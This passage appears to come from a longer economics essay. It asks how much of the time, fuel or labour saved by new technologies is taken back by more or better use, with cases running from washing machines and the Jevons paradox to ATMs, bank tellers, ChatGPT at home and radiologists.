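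The same pattern appears with household help. In 199 of the recovered farm records from the 1920s, women who had help with the housework did more of it themselves than women who had none. This is probably because households with more to do needed more help, not because help created extra work.

Bittman and his co-authors knew of this problem, as Gershuny acknowledges, but could not correct for it with their data. They could compare women with similar incomes and families, but not women who would have had the same amount of housework without the machines. Gershuny's reply is therefore enough to reject the claim that appliances add to housework, but it is not evidence that they reduce it. The Australian result also still counts against very large savings. If a typical appliance saved ten hours a week, the comparison would hide the saving only if owners had far more housework than non-owners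 to begin with.

### An experiment with piped water

Random assignment removes the problem because chance decides which homes get the technology, so large and small households end up in both groups. *Happiness on Tap* (Devoto, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment of this kind in Tangiers, Morocco, with homeowners who had no water connection of their own and fetched water from free public taps. A random subset received an offer of a connection on interest-free credit, with a simplified procedure for buying it, and 69% accepted.

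Devoto and colleagues found that a water connection saved households a good deal of time, which they used for leisure and social activities rather than productive ones. Their health did not improve, but they quarrelled less over water, both within the family and with neighbours. Within six months they reported substantially higher well-being, despite having to pay for the connection.

This is the cleanest evidence here that a household technology can save time that people then keep for themselves. The 1920s American comparisons, which found that running water saved no time, did not use random assignment.

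The result may not carry over to washing machines. Piped water removes the chore of carrying water, which nobody would do more of just because it became easier. A washing machine makes it easier to have clean clothes, and people may want more of those. Six months is also a short time for habits to change.

### ChatGPT at home

Chatbots are a new labour-saving technology in the home, and researchers can track their use in far more detail than they could for the washing machine. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households let the measurement company Comscore install tracking software in return for benefits such as free programs. The records show which site someone visited, when, and for how many seconds.

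The researchers sorted websites into leisure and "productive" ones, which cover unpaid tasks such as job hunting, education and travel planning. Simply comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would be misleading, since someone who starts a college course may take up ChatGPT and change their other browsing for the same reason. So Blank and colleagues gave each household an "exposure" score, based on how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose functions a chatbot could take over. They used this score as an instrument, meaning they looked only at differences in ChatGPT use that the score predicted, and assumed the score had no other effect on how a household's browsing changed.

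By one estimate, taking up ChatGPT multiplied households' leisure browsing by roughly four and a half (about 150 log points) and raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points. Time on productive tasks, including time in ChatGPT itself, did not change. Households used ChatGPT mostly during productive browsing, and they cut back on sites that a chatbot can replace, such as search engines and news.

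Blank and colleagues infer from these shifts that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. They suggest the gain is larger than in most workplace studies because people at home are often novices at the task and one question to a chatbot can replace visits to many sites. Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost* reports that users spent their saved time on leisure. Blank calls this good news for anyone with tedious chores, but is less pleased that people don't seem to be using the time to learn new skills.

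However, the browsing records don't directly show any saved time. If a household spends as long on its online chores as before but has become twice as efficient at them, it is getting twice as much done or doing it to a higher standard, and the absorption share for those tasks is 100%. The extra leisure on the computer must then have replaced something else, such as television, phone use or sleep.

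Blank and colleagues base their conclusion on a model of how households divide their time online. They used rainfall, which changes how long people spend browsing, to estimate how leisure and productive browsing normally respond when total browsing time rises. Households that took up ChatGPT spent more time online but no more time on productive tasks. In the model, this implies that those tasks had become quicker. The time saving is therefore relative to an estimate of what the households would otherwise have done. The efficiency gain also depends on the model, because nobody observed what the households produced.

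The size of the leisure effect is another reason for caution. A household one standard deviation above the average in exposure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. An estimate of 150 log points therefore means that such a household's leisure browsing grew only about 4% more than an average household's. Many things other than ChatGPT could cause a difference that small. Someone who spent 2021 studying or looking for work online would score high on exposure and might well watch more films once the course or the search ended. Blank and colleagues adjust for each household's broad mix of browsing, income and age group, and region, which reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

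The data also leave out phones and everything people do offline. The records would show more leisure if ChatGPT users started watching films on their laptops instead of their televisions, and less productive work if they started shopping on their phones instead of their laptops, even if they spent the same amount of time on each activity. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT changed what people do on their home computers, but much weaker evidence about how much free time it gave them.

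### Higher standards or other tasks?

After 1965, any rise in standards for cooking and cleaning was too small to keep hours from falling. Before 1965, cleaning is the task where higher standards most likely used up all the time that technology saved, since its hours barely changed.

Rural wives spent 48 minutes a day on laundry in the 1920s and 25 in the 2000s. If their loads grew tenfold, as Cowan estimated for the average housewife, they were washing 19 times as much per minute, and their old load would have taken them only 2.5 minutes a day. The absorption share is then (25 − 2.5) ÷ (48 − 2.5), or 49%. If the loads only tripled, it is 42%. Larger loads therefore used up roughly half of the possible saving in laundry time, and this estimate depends little on how much the loads grew.

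Childcare is the main unpaid task on which parents now spend more time. These are the average weekly hours of married American parents:

| Year | Mothers' housework | Mothers' childcare | Fathers' housework | Fathers' childcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 35.7 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 1975 | 26.6 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 1985 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 1995 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| 2009–10 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

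The 1995 survey was small, so its figures are less reliable. Between 1975 and 2009–10, the combined childcare time of a mother and father rose from 9.7 to 20.9 hours a week, while family size settled at about two children. Measured by weekly care per child, the standard roughly doubled. The increase has not reversed since. The Society Pages reports that in diaries up to 2023, women averaged 1.8 hours of childcare a day and men one hour.

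The Society Pages' *Interpreting changing household patterns* (2015) links how parents now raise children to their efforts to secure upward mobility for them. On that account, the standard for childcare has become partly relative, because parents who want their child to get into a selective college have to keep up with other parents.

So time spent on housework fell, while time spent on childcare rose overall. Most of the time saved on cooking, cleaning and laundry went to other activities, including paid work, and the time that went to childcare met a rising standard. But the timing makes it unlikely that easier housework caused the standard to rise. Between 1965 and 1975, when mothers' housework fell fastest, their childcare fell too. Most of the increase in childcare came after 1985, when housework was falling much more slowly, and fathers' childcare more than doubled although they had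 not saved much time on housework.

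## Coal, lamps and cars: efficiency taken as more or better use

Nobody measured how clean homes became, so research on housework can only infer how much saved time went into higher standards. The evidence on energy is better, because fuel, light and engine power are measured in fixed units and some records go back centuries. Getting more light from a tonne of fuel is also much like getting more work from an hour.

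### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would make Britain burn more of it. He was responding to the view, often offered to people who worried that the country would run out of coal, that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer.

Jevons gave the example of a blast furnace that needs less coal for each ton of iron. Profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. Jevons accepted that this might not happen in every industry, but thought that growth in one would raise coal use in others. He left out household fires, which burned up to a third of the country's coal, and thought families could cut back by giving up some comfort.

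Jevons's main evidence was the steam engine. In 1769 an average engine could raise 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, and by 1859 an average Cornish engine could raise 54 million. He called this at least a tenfold improvement, though he wasn't sure whether the later figure was for a bigger bushel, in which case the improvement was about sevenfold. Over the same period, steam power spread from draining mines to much of British industry. The first engines had wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run them. Jevons wrote that Thomas Savery's engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high".

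He also cited Scottish ironworks, which had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds while their total coal use rose tenfold.

### From efficiency to fuel use

Whether Jevons was right about a particular fuel depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. People buy coal and electricity for the services they provide, such as light, heat or travel. If a lamp gives 1% more light per unit of fuel, light becomes about 1% cheaper. If the price elasticity of demand for light is ε, people use about ε% more light, while each unit of light takes 1% less fuel. Fuel use therefore changes by about (ε − 1)%.

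For larger improvements, the exact version is:

new fuel use ÷ old fuel use = (new efficiency ÷ old efficiency)^(ε − 1)

These are the results when efficiency doubles:

| Elasticity of demand | Use of the service | Fuel use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | +23% | −38% | 23% |
| 1 | +100% | no change | 100% |
| 1.3 | +146% | +23% | 146% |

Rebound is the part of the expected saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. If use stayed the same, doubling efficiency would save 50% of the fuel. With an elasticity of 0.3 it saves only 38%, so 23% of the expected saving is lost. With an elasticity of 1.3 the rebound is above 100% and total fuel use rises, which energy economists call backfire. Rebound is calculated in the same way as the absorption share, by dividing growth in use by growth in efficiency.

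Everyone who forecasts fuel use assumes some elasticity, knowingly or not. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, describe two caricatures. An "efficiency optimist" expects a 10% improvement in efficiency to cut fuel use by 10%, which is right only if the elasticity is 0. A "lazy economist" expects fuel use to stay the same because the price of fuel hasn't changed, which is right only if the elasticity is 1.

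The formula exaggerates the rebound because it treats fuel as the whole cost of the service. If fuel is half the cost, doubling efficiency lowers the price by a quarter rather than half. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, fuel use then falls by about 27%.

This makes Jevons's iron example look less convincing. A threefold gain in efficiency could have caused a tenfold rise in coal use by itself only if demand for Scottish iron had an elasticity of about 3, or more once the other costs of making iron are included. Railways, iron ships and machinery were also creating demand for iron, so efficiency probably caused only part of the increase. His steam engine example is better, since Savery's engine shows that some uses of coal were impossible until engines improved. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 called Jevons's argument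 about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated".

### How large rebounds are

A direct rebound is extra use of the service that became cheaper, as when the owner of an efficient car drives more. An indirect rebound is when the owner spends the money saved on other things that take energy to make or use. The economy-wide rebound includes both, and also effects on prices and growth. If efficient cars reduce the demand for petrol, its price falls and other people buy more of it.

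Direct rebounds in rich countries are usually well below 100%. Fouquet and Pearson cite a review that put the figure for household lighting at 5–20%. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a long-run estimate of about 32% for road transport. Poorer people seem to respond more. An estimate for lighting in poor rural Indian households in the 1990s ranged from 50% to 200%, presumably because many had much less light than they wanted.

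Estimates of the rebound across a whole economy are higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 of these estimates. The average was 58% in the 21 studies that simulated the economy with a standard type of model, and 71% in the 12 that used other methods. The 71% is probably too high for the long run, because the listed results average 71% only if one study of 55 countries is counted at its short-run estimate of 90%. Using that study's long-run estimate of −36% would lower the average to about 60%. But a negative rebound is hard to explain, and Brockway and colleagues note that this result contradicts every other study in the field.

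Backfire is less common. Six of the 33 estimates exceed 100% in their main results, two of them only for particular industries. The other four cover Scotland, the United States, China and a group of 40 economies. The estimate for the 40 economies averages 150%, but results for individual countries range from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia, so the average means little. Even the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that argues that rebounds are large, describes backfire as "by no means the norm" in its *FAQ* on rebound.

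The Scottish result of just over 130% depends heavily on the area being modelled. A similar model of the whole United Kingdom gave about 30%. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when its power gets cheaper to produce, it exports more and burns more fuel to do so. Some of that increase replaces generation elsewhere in Britain.

Economists dispute the economy-wide figure because nobody can observe it. Estimating it requires comparing actual energy use with what it would have been without the improvement, while accounting for everything else that changed. The simulations depend heavily on how easily firms can substitute energy for labour and equipment, and modellers have little evidence for the values they choose. Most simulations also assume that improving efficiency costs nothing. Researchers who use historical data avoid some of these assumptions but struggle to separate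 efficiency from other causes of growth. Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to two studies, which found rebounds of about 50% and 100%. Their conclusion that rebound may offset more than half of the expected saving is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a country that becomes more efficient saves a lot of energy or none.

No such measurements exist for AI yet. He and colleagues used rebound figures from older technologies to calculate that full adoption of AI in the United States would cut energy use in commercial buildings but raise it in industry and transport. The increases depend on those figures, which they set much higher for industry and transport than for buildings.

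### Three hundred years of lighting

Lighting is the best historical case of demand growing faster than efficiency at first and then more slowly. Fouquet and Pearson assembled British prices and quantities of light, measured in lumen-hours, from the candle accounts of schools, colleges and the Navy, gas company records and government statistics. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt bulb about 700. In 1800 the average person used 1,100 lumen-hours a year, equivalent to burning one wax candle for 14 minutes a day.

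In this table, all amounts of money are in pounds of the year 2000, and spending is price multiplied by quantity:

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours per person | Spending on light per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | £9 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | £34 |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | £64 |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3,100,000 | £56 |
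| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13,000,000 | £33 |

In the nineteenth century, people spent more on light as it became cheaper. In the twentieth, they spent less, although their incomes rose fivefold. If the price and income elasticities of demand had both been 1 throughout, light use per person would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually grew about 230-fold and about 50-fold, respectively.

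To separate the effects of price and income, Fouquet and Pearson estimated an elasticity for each over every 50-year period from 1715 onwards and averaged the results around each year. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s and fell below 1 around 1900. It has since stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. These estimates imply that, if nothing else changed, more efficient lamps increased the fuel used for lighting until about 1900 and reduced it afterwards.

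The peak came when gas lighting reached the middle classes and kerosene lamps reached poorer homes. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a little light only helped people finish their chores, while good light let them work, study and meet friends after dark. The exact height of the peak is doubtful. Their method gave nonsensical income effects for the 1850s and 1860s, so they dropped those estimates, and they acknowledge that the elasticities could be artifacts of the method. The fall from above 1 to below 1 is more reliable, since it also appears in the simple comparison of prices, incomes and quantities.

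Demand for light partly levelled off. Consumption was fairly flat in the last quarter of the twentieth century, and by 2000 a 10% rise in income increased it by only about 3%, compared with 33% in the 1880s. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, finds a similar rise and fall in the effect of income across British energy services. The response to price weakened much less. Bulbs had also hardly improved between the 1930s and the 1990s, and consumption began to grow again around when compact fluorescent bulbs arrived. So the flat consumption doesn't show that people had as much light as they could want.

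Lumen-hours also combine two kinds of growth. A family that lights a second room has more units, while one that replaces a candle with a 60-watt bulb has a higher standard, with about 54 times as much light in the same room. British families did both, and the totals don't show how much of the growth came from each.

### Cars with better engines

Cars allow a closer look at quality, because official records give the weight and power of each model. Fuel use follows the same arithmetic as hours of work:

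fuel = miles × work per mile ÷ efficiency

Moving a heavy, powerful car one mile takes more work than moving a light, slow one. If carmakers use a more efficient engine to move a heavier car at the same miles per gallon, drivers save no fuel even if they drive no farther.

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how much of this happened in the United States between 1980 and 2006. He used about 27,000 records of cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and most SUVs). He compared vehicles from the same year to estimate how much fuel economy fell with each extra pound or unit of horsepower. Among cars, 10% less weight went with about 4.2% better fuel economy, and 10% less horsepower with about 2.6%. He then looked at how fuel economy changed from year to year among vehicles of equal weight and power, and took that change as technical progress.

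If weight, horsepower and torque (an engine's turning force) had stayed at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60%, but it rose by 15%. A 60% rise would have cut the fuel used per mile by 37.5%, while the actual rise cut it by 13%. Heavier and more powerful vehicles therefore used up about 65% of the possible saving.

These are averages for the models on offer, not weighted by sales:

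| | Cars, 1980 | Cars, 2006 | Light trucks, 1980 | Light trucks, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | 22.9 | 27.1 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Weight in pounds | 3,042 | 3,455 | 3,877 | 4,428 |
| Horsepower | 111 | 247 | 139 | 237 |
| Estimated acceleration time in seconds | 13.1 | 8.1 | 13.2 | 9.7 |

By the same calculation, the absorption share was about 58% for cars and 29% for light trucks. The share for all vehicles is higher than both because buyers switched from cars to trucks, which rose from about 20% of sales in 1980 to over 51% in 2004. Among cars, Knittel's trade-offs imply that extra horsepower accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fuel economy given up, and extra weight for most of the rest.

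A rebound study that counts only miles would miss the fuel savings lost to heavier, faster cars. Suppose better technology alone could cut the fuel needed for each mile by 37.5%, but the car also gets heavier and faster, so the actual cut is 13%. If extra driving then takes back 32% of that saving, the driver uses about 9% less fuel. Most of the lost savings come from the heavier, faster car, and relatively little from the extra miles.

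The car case is unusually good evidence that a quality standard rose and used up an efficiency gain, but weaker evidence that the gain caused the rise. Petrol became 30% cheaper in real terms between 1980 and 2004, and the government did not tighten its fuel economy standard for cars after 1990, so buyers had little reason to put fuel economy first. Knittel's estimate of progress may also include some extra spending on engine technology, although his checks suggest the effect is small.

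Data from before and after these years support the view that prices and rules matter. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) divides its data on new vehicles, which begin in 1975, into three periods. Until the early 1980s, fuel economy rose quickly while weight and power fell. For the next twenty years, weight and power rose and fuel economy slipped. Since 2004 all three have generally risen together, with fuel economy up 41% to a record 27.2 miles per gallon for 2024 models. Without electric and plug-in hybrid cars, the figure would be 25.6. Engineers improved vehicles in all three periods, but the share of the improvement that went into size and speed changed a great deal. Knittel found that technical progress was fastest in the early 1980s, when petrol was expensive and the standards were rising.

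### Faster travel and longer trips

Savings in time can rebound in the same way as savings in fuel. Someone who drives ten miles to work at 20 miles an hour takes half an hour. A new motorway that doubles the speed would save 15 minutes. If the commuter then moves to a bigger house 20 miles from work, the trip takes half an hour again and the rebound in time is 100%. The household has taken the gain as a better home, and a survey of commuting times would show no change.

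The size of a time rebound depends on how much of a trip's cost is time. Suppose a half-hour trip uses $5 of fuel and the driver values the time at $10. Doubling the speed halves the time cost but cuts the total by only a third, from $15 to $10, so it encourages less extra travel than it would if time were the only cost.

Self-driving cars could have a similar effect without going any faster, because a passenger who can read or sleep loses less by sitting in traffic. He and his colleagues cite projections that self-driving services could increase the miles vehicles travel by up to 60%. Some of those extra miles could come from people who now take the bus or can't drive.

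### From fuel to labour

People who expect AI to create jobs often cite the "Jevons paradox". Jevons wrote about labour before turning to coal, arguing that new machinery puts people out of work at first but eventually increases employment, because customers buy more of the cheaper product. His example was the sewing machine, which he thought, without giving figures, had raised the wages of many seamstresses and perhaps harmed none.

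The arithmetic and the problem of boundaries both carry over from fuel to labour. A firm that cuts its prices with AI may hire more people because it takes customers from rivals, much as Scotland's electricity exports displace power stations in England. Counting only that firm's jobs would make AI look better for employment than it is. Wages, like fuel, are only part of a product's cost, so halving the hours of work needed to make it doesn't halve its price.

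Labour differs from fuel in that workers can choose how much effort to make. A worker with a faster tool can rest, as many Korean users of AI apparently did, take more care, or stay late to impress a manager. An hour on the payroll is therefore a much less exact measure of effort than a tonne of coal is of heat, and workers and managers may want different things from the time saved.

A tool can also replace the worker. A steam engine always burns some coal, however efficient it becomes, so a large enough rise in demand can always increase coal use. But a machine that does the whole job needs no worker, so demand can grow without adding any hours. The rebound formula doesn't cover this case. With an elasticity of 1.3, hours rise by 23% when work per hour doubles and by 52% when it quadruples. They keep rising as long as some of the work needs a person, but fall to zero when none of it does.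 Growing employment in an occupation that has just adopted a tool is therefore poor evidence of what will happen once the tool can do the job alone.

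## Office computers, bank machines and medical imaging

Computers spread through American offices from the 1960s onwards, and many experts expected them to eliminate clerical jobs. The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin modelled the whole US economy using engineers' estimates of how much labour computers would save. They predicted 11 million fewer jobs by 1990 and 20 million fewer by 2000, but losses on that scale never came. In *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, Attewell (1994) tried to explain why heavy spending on computers had done so little for measured productivity. He argued that this was partly because offices used the saved time to produce more paperwork and polish it.

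### Word processors and spreadsheets

Attewell, a sociologist, studied 187 firms in the New York area and the tasks they had computerised, such as paying bills, taking orders and assessing loans. He had complete figures for 489 of these tasks. Managers reported that, compared with the previous technology, output per worker had risen by an average of 78% and the volume of work by 76%. On those averages, the absorption share is 76 ÷ 78, or about 97%. Employment fell in 19% of the tasks, rose in 20% and stayed the same in the rest. Together, these changes added 1.3% to the firms' total employment.

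The 97% depends on managers' estimates, and it doesn't separate higher volume, such as more invoices, from higher standards, such as more drafts of each letter. Attewell reports that documents went through more drafts and that designers made more drawings before settling on a design, but his survey doesn't show how much of the 76% came from such changes. Some of the 76% would have come from ordinary business growth.

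Experiments suggest that much of the extra work achieved little. In one that Attewell describes, people writing on a word processor made nearly five times as many changes as people writing by hand. Most of the difference came from refining the text, but independent experts judged that fewer than half of these refinements made it easier to understand. Overall, the word-processed documents were no better than the handwritten ones.

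In a study of more than a thousand tax auditors at the US Internal Revenue Service, the auditors said that using laptops improved the quality of their work, but their case files showed no improvement in quality or speed. The use of several software features was associated with slower work. Many auditors believed that a word-processed report would make taxpayers more likely to accept an unfavourable result, but it made no difference. They used word processing more in large and disputed cases, so the difficulty of those cases may explain some of the slowness.

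Spreadsheets gave managers similar confidence. Researchers asked managers and business students to plan a production schedule, and let some of them try out alternatives on a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet users made no better decisions than the others but believed they had, and still believed it after the researchers told them about the method's limits. In other experiments, the same technique sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

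These results concern whether the extra work was worthwhile. Attewell's observations of firms are better evidence that people came to expect it. In several firms, almost any request for new equipment had to include a spreadsheet model of its costs and benefits, often with charts, where an earlier generation of managers might have sent a short memo. Managers often prepared these proposals at home, in hours that payroll systems would not record.

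Competition could also raise a standard. When insurance companies began to process medical claims by computer, employers asked them for detailed breakdowns of how each dollar was spent, which nobody had provided when clerks kept the records by hand. Insurers that couldn't provide the breakdowns lost clients to those that could, so the breakdowns became a relative standard. Some of the extra work benefited nobody, as when hospital computers sent out so many duplicate bills that insurers needed their own computers to catch them.

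Higher standards took up only some of the saved time. Workers also had to keep learning new software, since the average program in the firms Attewell studied was three or four years old. Email also used time by moving some conversations into writing, which is slower than speech.

### Typists, bookkeepers and managers

Office computers did displace some clerks. Attewell cites a study of 40 industries between 1972 and 1978, in which each 10% increase in an industry's stock of computers went with 1.8% fewer clerical jobs, after allowing for changes in output and wages. Meanwhile, the number of managers in the United States nearly doubled, from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988. Attewell suspects much of this growth came from managers' demand for the figures that computers could now supply, though his only evidence for the link is case studies. Total employment can therefore stay steady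 despite a large change in who has a job.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives current numbers for some of the occupations that computers changed most:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | 26,500 | −34.4% |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | 134,300 | −15.9% |
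| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical and executive | 1,889,800 | 1,775,700 | −6.0% |

Typing has almost vanished as an occupation, although people type more than ever. The word processor made it easy enough for other workers to do their own typing, so they took over the typists' work, much as drivers took over the grocer's deliveries. Attewell points out that this can cost a firm money, because an executive who types a memo earns far more than a secretary.

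People often say that spreadsheets replaced bookkeeping clerks with accountants and analysts, who could use the faster calculations to answer more questions. The projections are consistent with this, since bookkeeping clerks are among the 30 occupations with the largest expected losses, while accountants and financial analysts are not. But the projections start more than four decades after the first electronic spreadsheets and also reflect the effects of accounting software and AI, so they can't show how many bookkeeping jobs the spreadsheet eliminated or how many analyst jobs it created. They do show that over 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks still have jobs, so near-instant arithmetic did not remove the need for people to keep the accounts.

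### Bank tellers before and after 2010

Automated teller machines (ATMs) took over the most familiar part of a bank teller's job, handing out cash. Econlife (2015) reports figures from the economist James Bessen showing that the number of ATMs in the United States rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

The blog Conversable Economist (2015) summarises Bessen's explanation. ATMs reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time advising customers and selling them accounts and loans.

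According to a passage that the commenter paxys quoted in an online discussion of ATMs, tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. If the changes were exactly a third and 40%, a city that started with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers would have needed only 1,333 tellers for the same branches, but 1,867 for 140 branches. The extra branches would have preserved 533 of the 667 jobs that could have been lost, an absorption share of 80%.

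The ATM was only one reason banks opened new branches. Governments were also loosening their rules on where banks could open them, and the economy was growing. Without those changes, the ATM might have eliminated many more teller jobs.

Higher volume absorbed most of the productivity gains. Banks opened more branches, and Attewell notes that customers also began to withdraw smaller sums more often. Banking also became more convenient, because people could get cash at any hour and often had a branch closer to home. But a higher standard of service protects jobs only if people have to do the extra work. The extra branches needed tellers, but a machine could provide cash at midnight without one.

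Bank teller jobs began to decline after about 2010. The University of Michigan puts the number of tellers that year at about 600,000. In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 339,200 in 2025 and projects 294,500 by 2035. If the 2010 and 2025 figures are comparable, more than two-fifths of the jobs disappeared in fifteen years.

The number of branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009, according to *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024). The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, puts the decline since then at roughly 20,000. This drop of about 22% explains only around half of the lost teller jobs, so the remaining branches must employ fewer tellers each. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the trend to online banking, including cheque deposits by phone, and to machines that handle more kinds of transaction or let one teller serve several branches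 by video.

Fortune (2026) describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, and concludes that the ATM was little threat to a teller in mid-career in the 1980s. That conclusion is fair, since most of those tellers would have reached retirement age by about 2010. But customers still had reasons to visit a branch after ATMs arrived, and the phone later removed many of those reasons. Teller employment up to 2010 gave no indication of what would follow.

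### Why automation can first raise and then reduce employment

Employment in some manufacturing industries rose and fell over a much longer period. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) used two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Jobs in these industries grew for decades while machines rapidly raised output per worker, and in textiles and steel job growth lasted a century or more. Later, employment fell as productivity kept rising.

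Bessen attributes the reversal to a change in demand for cloth, which went from price-elastic to inelastic as people's wants were increasingly met. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so a lower price led them to buy a lot more. Once they had full wardrobes, a price cut of the same size increased their purchases much less.

Suppose a mill industry employs 1,000 workers, who each weave 10,000 yards of cloth a year, and the price falls in proportion to the labour in each yard. Output per worker then doubles three times. The elasticity of demand is 1.5 during the first doubling and 0.5 afterwards:

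| Stage | Yards per worker | Yards sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| First doubling, elasticity 1.5 | 20,000 | 28.3 million | 1,414 |
| Second doubling, elasticity 0.5 | 40,000 | 40 million | 1,000 |
| Third doubling, elasticity 0.5 | 80,000 | 56.6 million | 707 |

In the first step, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power of 1.5, or 2.83. Each worker makes twice as much, so the industry needs 2.83 ÷ 2 = 1.41 times as many workers. In the second step, sales grow by only 41% while output per worker doubles again, so employment falls by 29%, to 1,000 workers. It would have fallen to 707 if sales had not grown, so the absorption share is still 41%. An industry can therefore absorb a substantial part of its productivity gains and still lose many jobs.

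American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The main steel industry's production workforce fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

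In the model, people absorb productivity gains mainly by buying more. Better quality can prolong growth, because someone with enough shirts may still pay for better ones. This preserves jobs in the industry if the better shirt takes more labour to make, but not if a machine can produce it just as quickly.

Tellers don't fit the model perfectly either. Their jobs fell when a new technology let customers bank without visiting a branch, which could happen even if customers still wanted more banking. Elasticities estimated from the years of growth would not have predicted the fall, because they measure how people respond when a service gets cheaper, not when a different product replaces it.

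### Farm workers and telephone operators

The absorption share can be very small when demand has a natural limit, as it did in farming. In 1900, about two in five American workers were in agriculture. In 2025, farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers held 788,700 jobs and crop and nursery workers held another 546,800, together less than 1% of American jobs. People can eat only so much, so when food became cheaper they spent most of the savings on other things.

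Americans came to expect more meat, and fresh fruit out of season, but these rising standards fell far short of the productivity gains from tractors, fertiliser and better seeds. Suppose output per hour rises tenfold and the elasticity of demand for food is 0.2. Consumption then rises by 58%, whether through more food or through better food that takes more farming, and hours of work still fall by 84%. The absorption share is only about 6%. Better quality can easily absorb a small productivity gain, but demand would have to grow nearly tenfold to absorb a tenfold gain.

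Telephone operators lost their jobs for a different reason. In a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by hand. Automatic exchanges let callers dial the number themselves. The number of calls grew enormously, but dialled calls required no work from an operator. The United States had hundreds of thousands of operators around 1950 and has only a few thousand today.

The change took decades, partly because operators went on handling long-distance calls and requests for numbers after most local calls had become automatic. As long as some calls still needed a person, growth in telephone use could partly make up for the jobs lost to automation. Human operators could also take a message or track down a doctor, but this didn't save their jobs because most callers preferred a faster and cheaper connection.

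### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform humans at this work within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training.

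The advice was clearly wrong for the decade that followed. The American College of Radiology reports that the number of radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The Mayo Clinic uses AI extensively, and its number of radiologists has grown by 55% since 2016, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, when radiologists earned an average of $571,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of radiologists to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

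Experts disagree about the demand for scans. The Radiology Business article *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists* describes an editorial in which the economist David Cutler argued that lower use of imaging had helped to limit the shortage of radiologists. He cited a study showing flat or falling use between 2010 and 2016. In *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, Gonzalez (2026) reports a reply from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which cites substantial increases since 2016 in CT and MRI scans, the most detailed kinds, and a record workload per radiologist.

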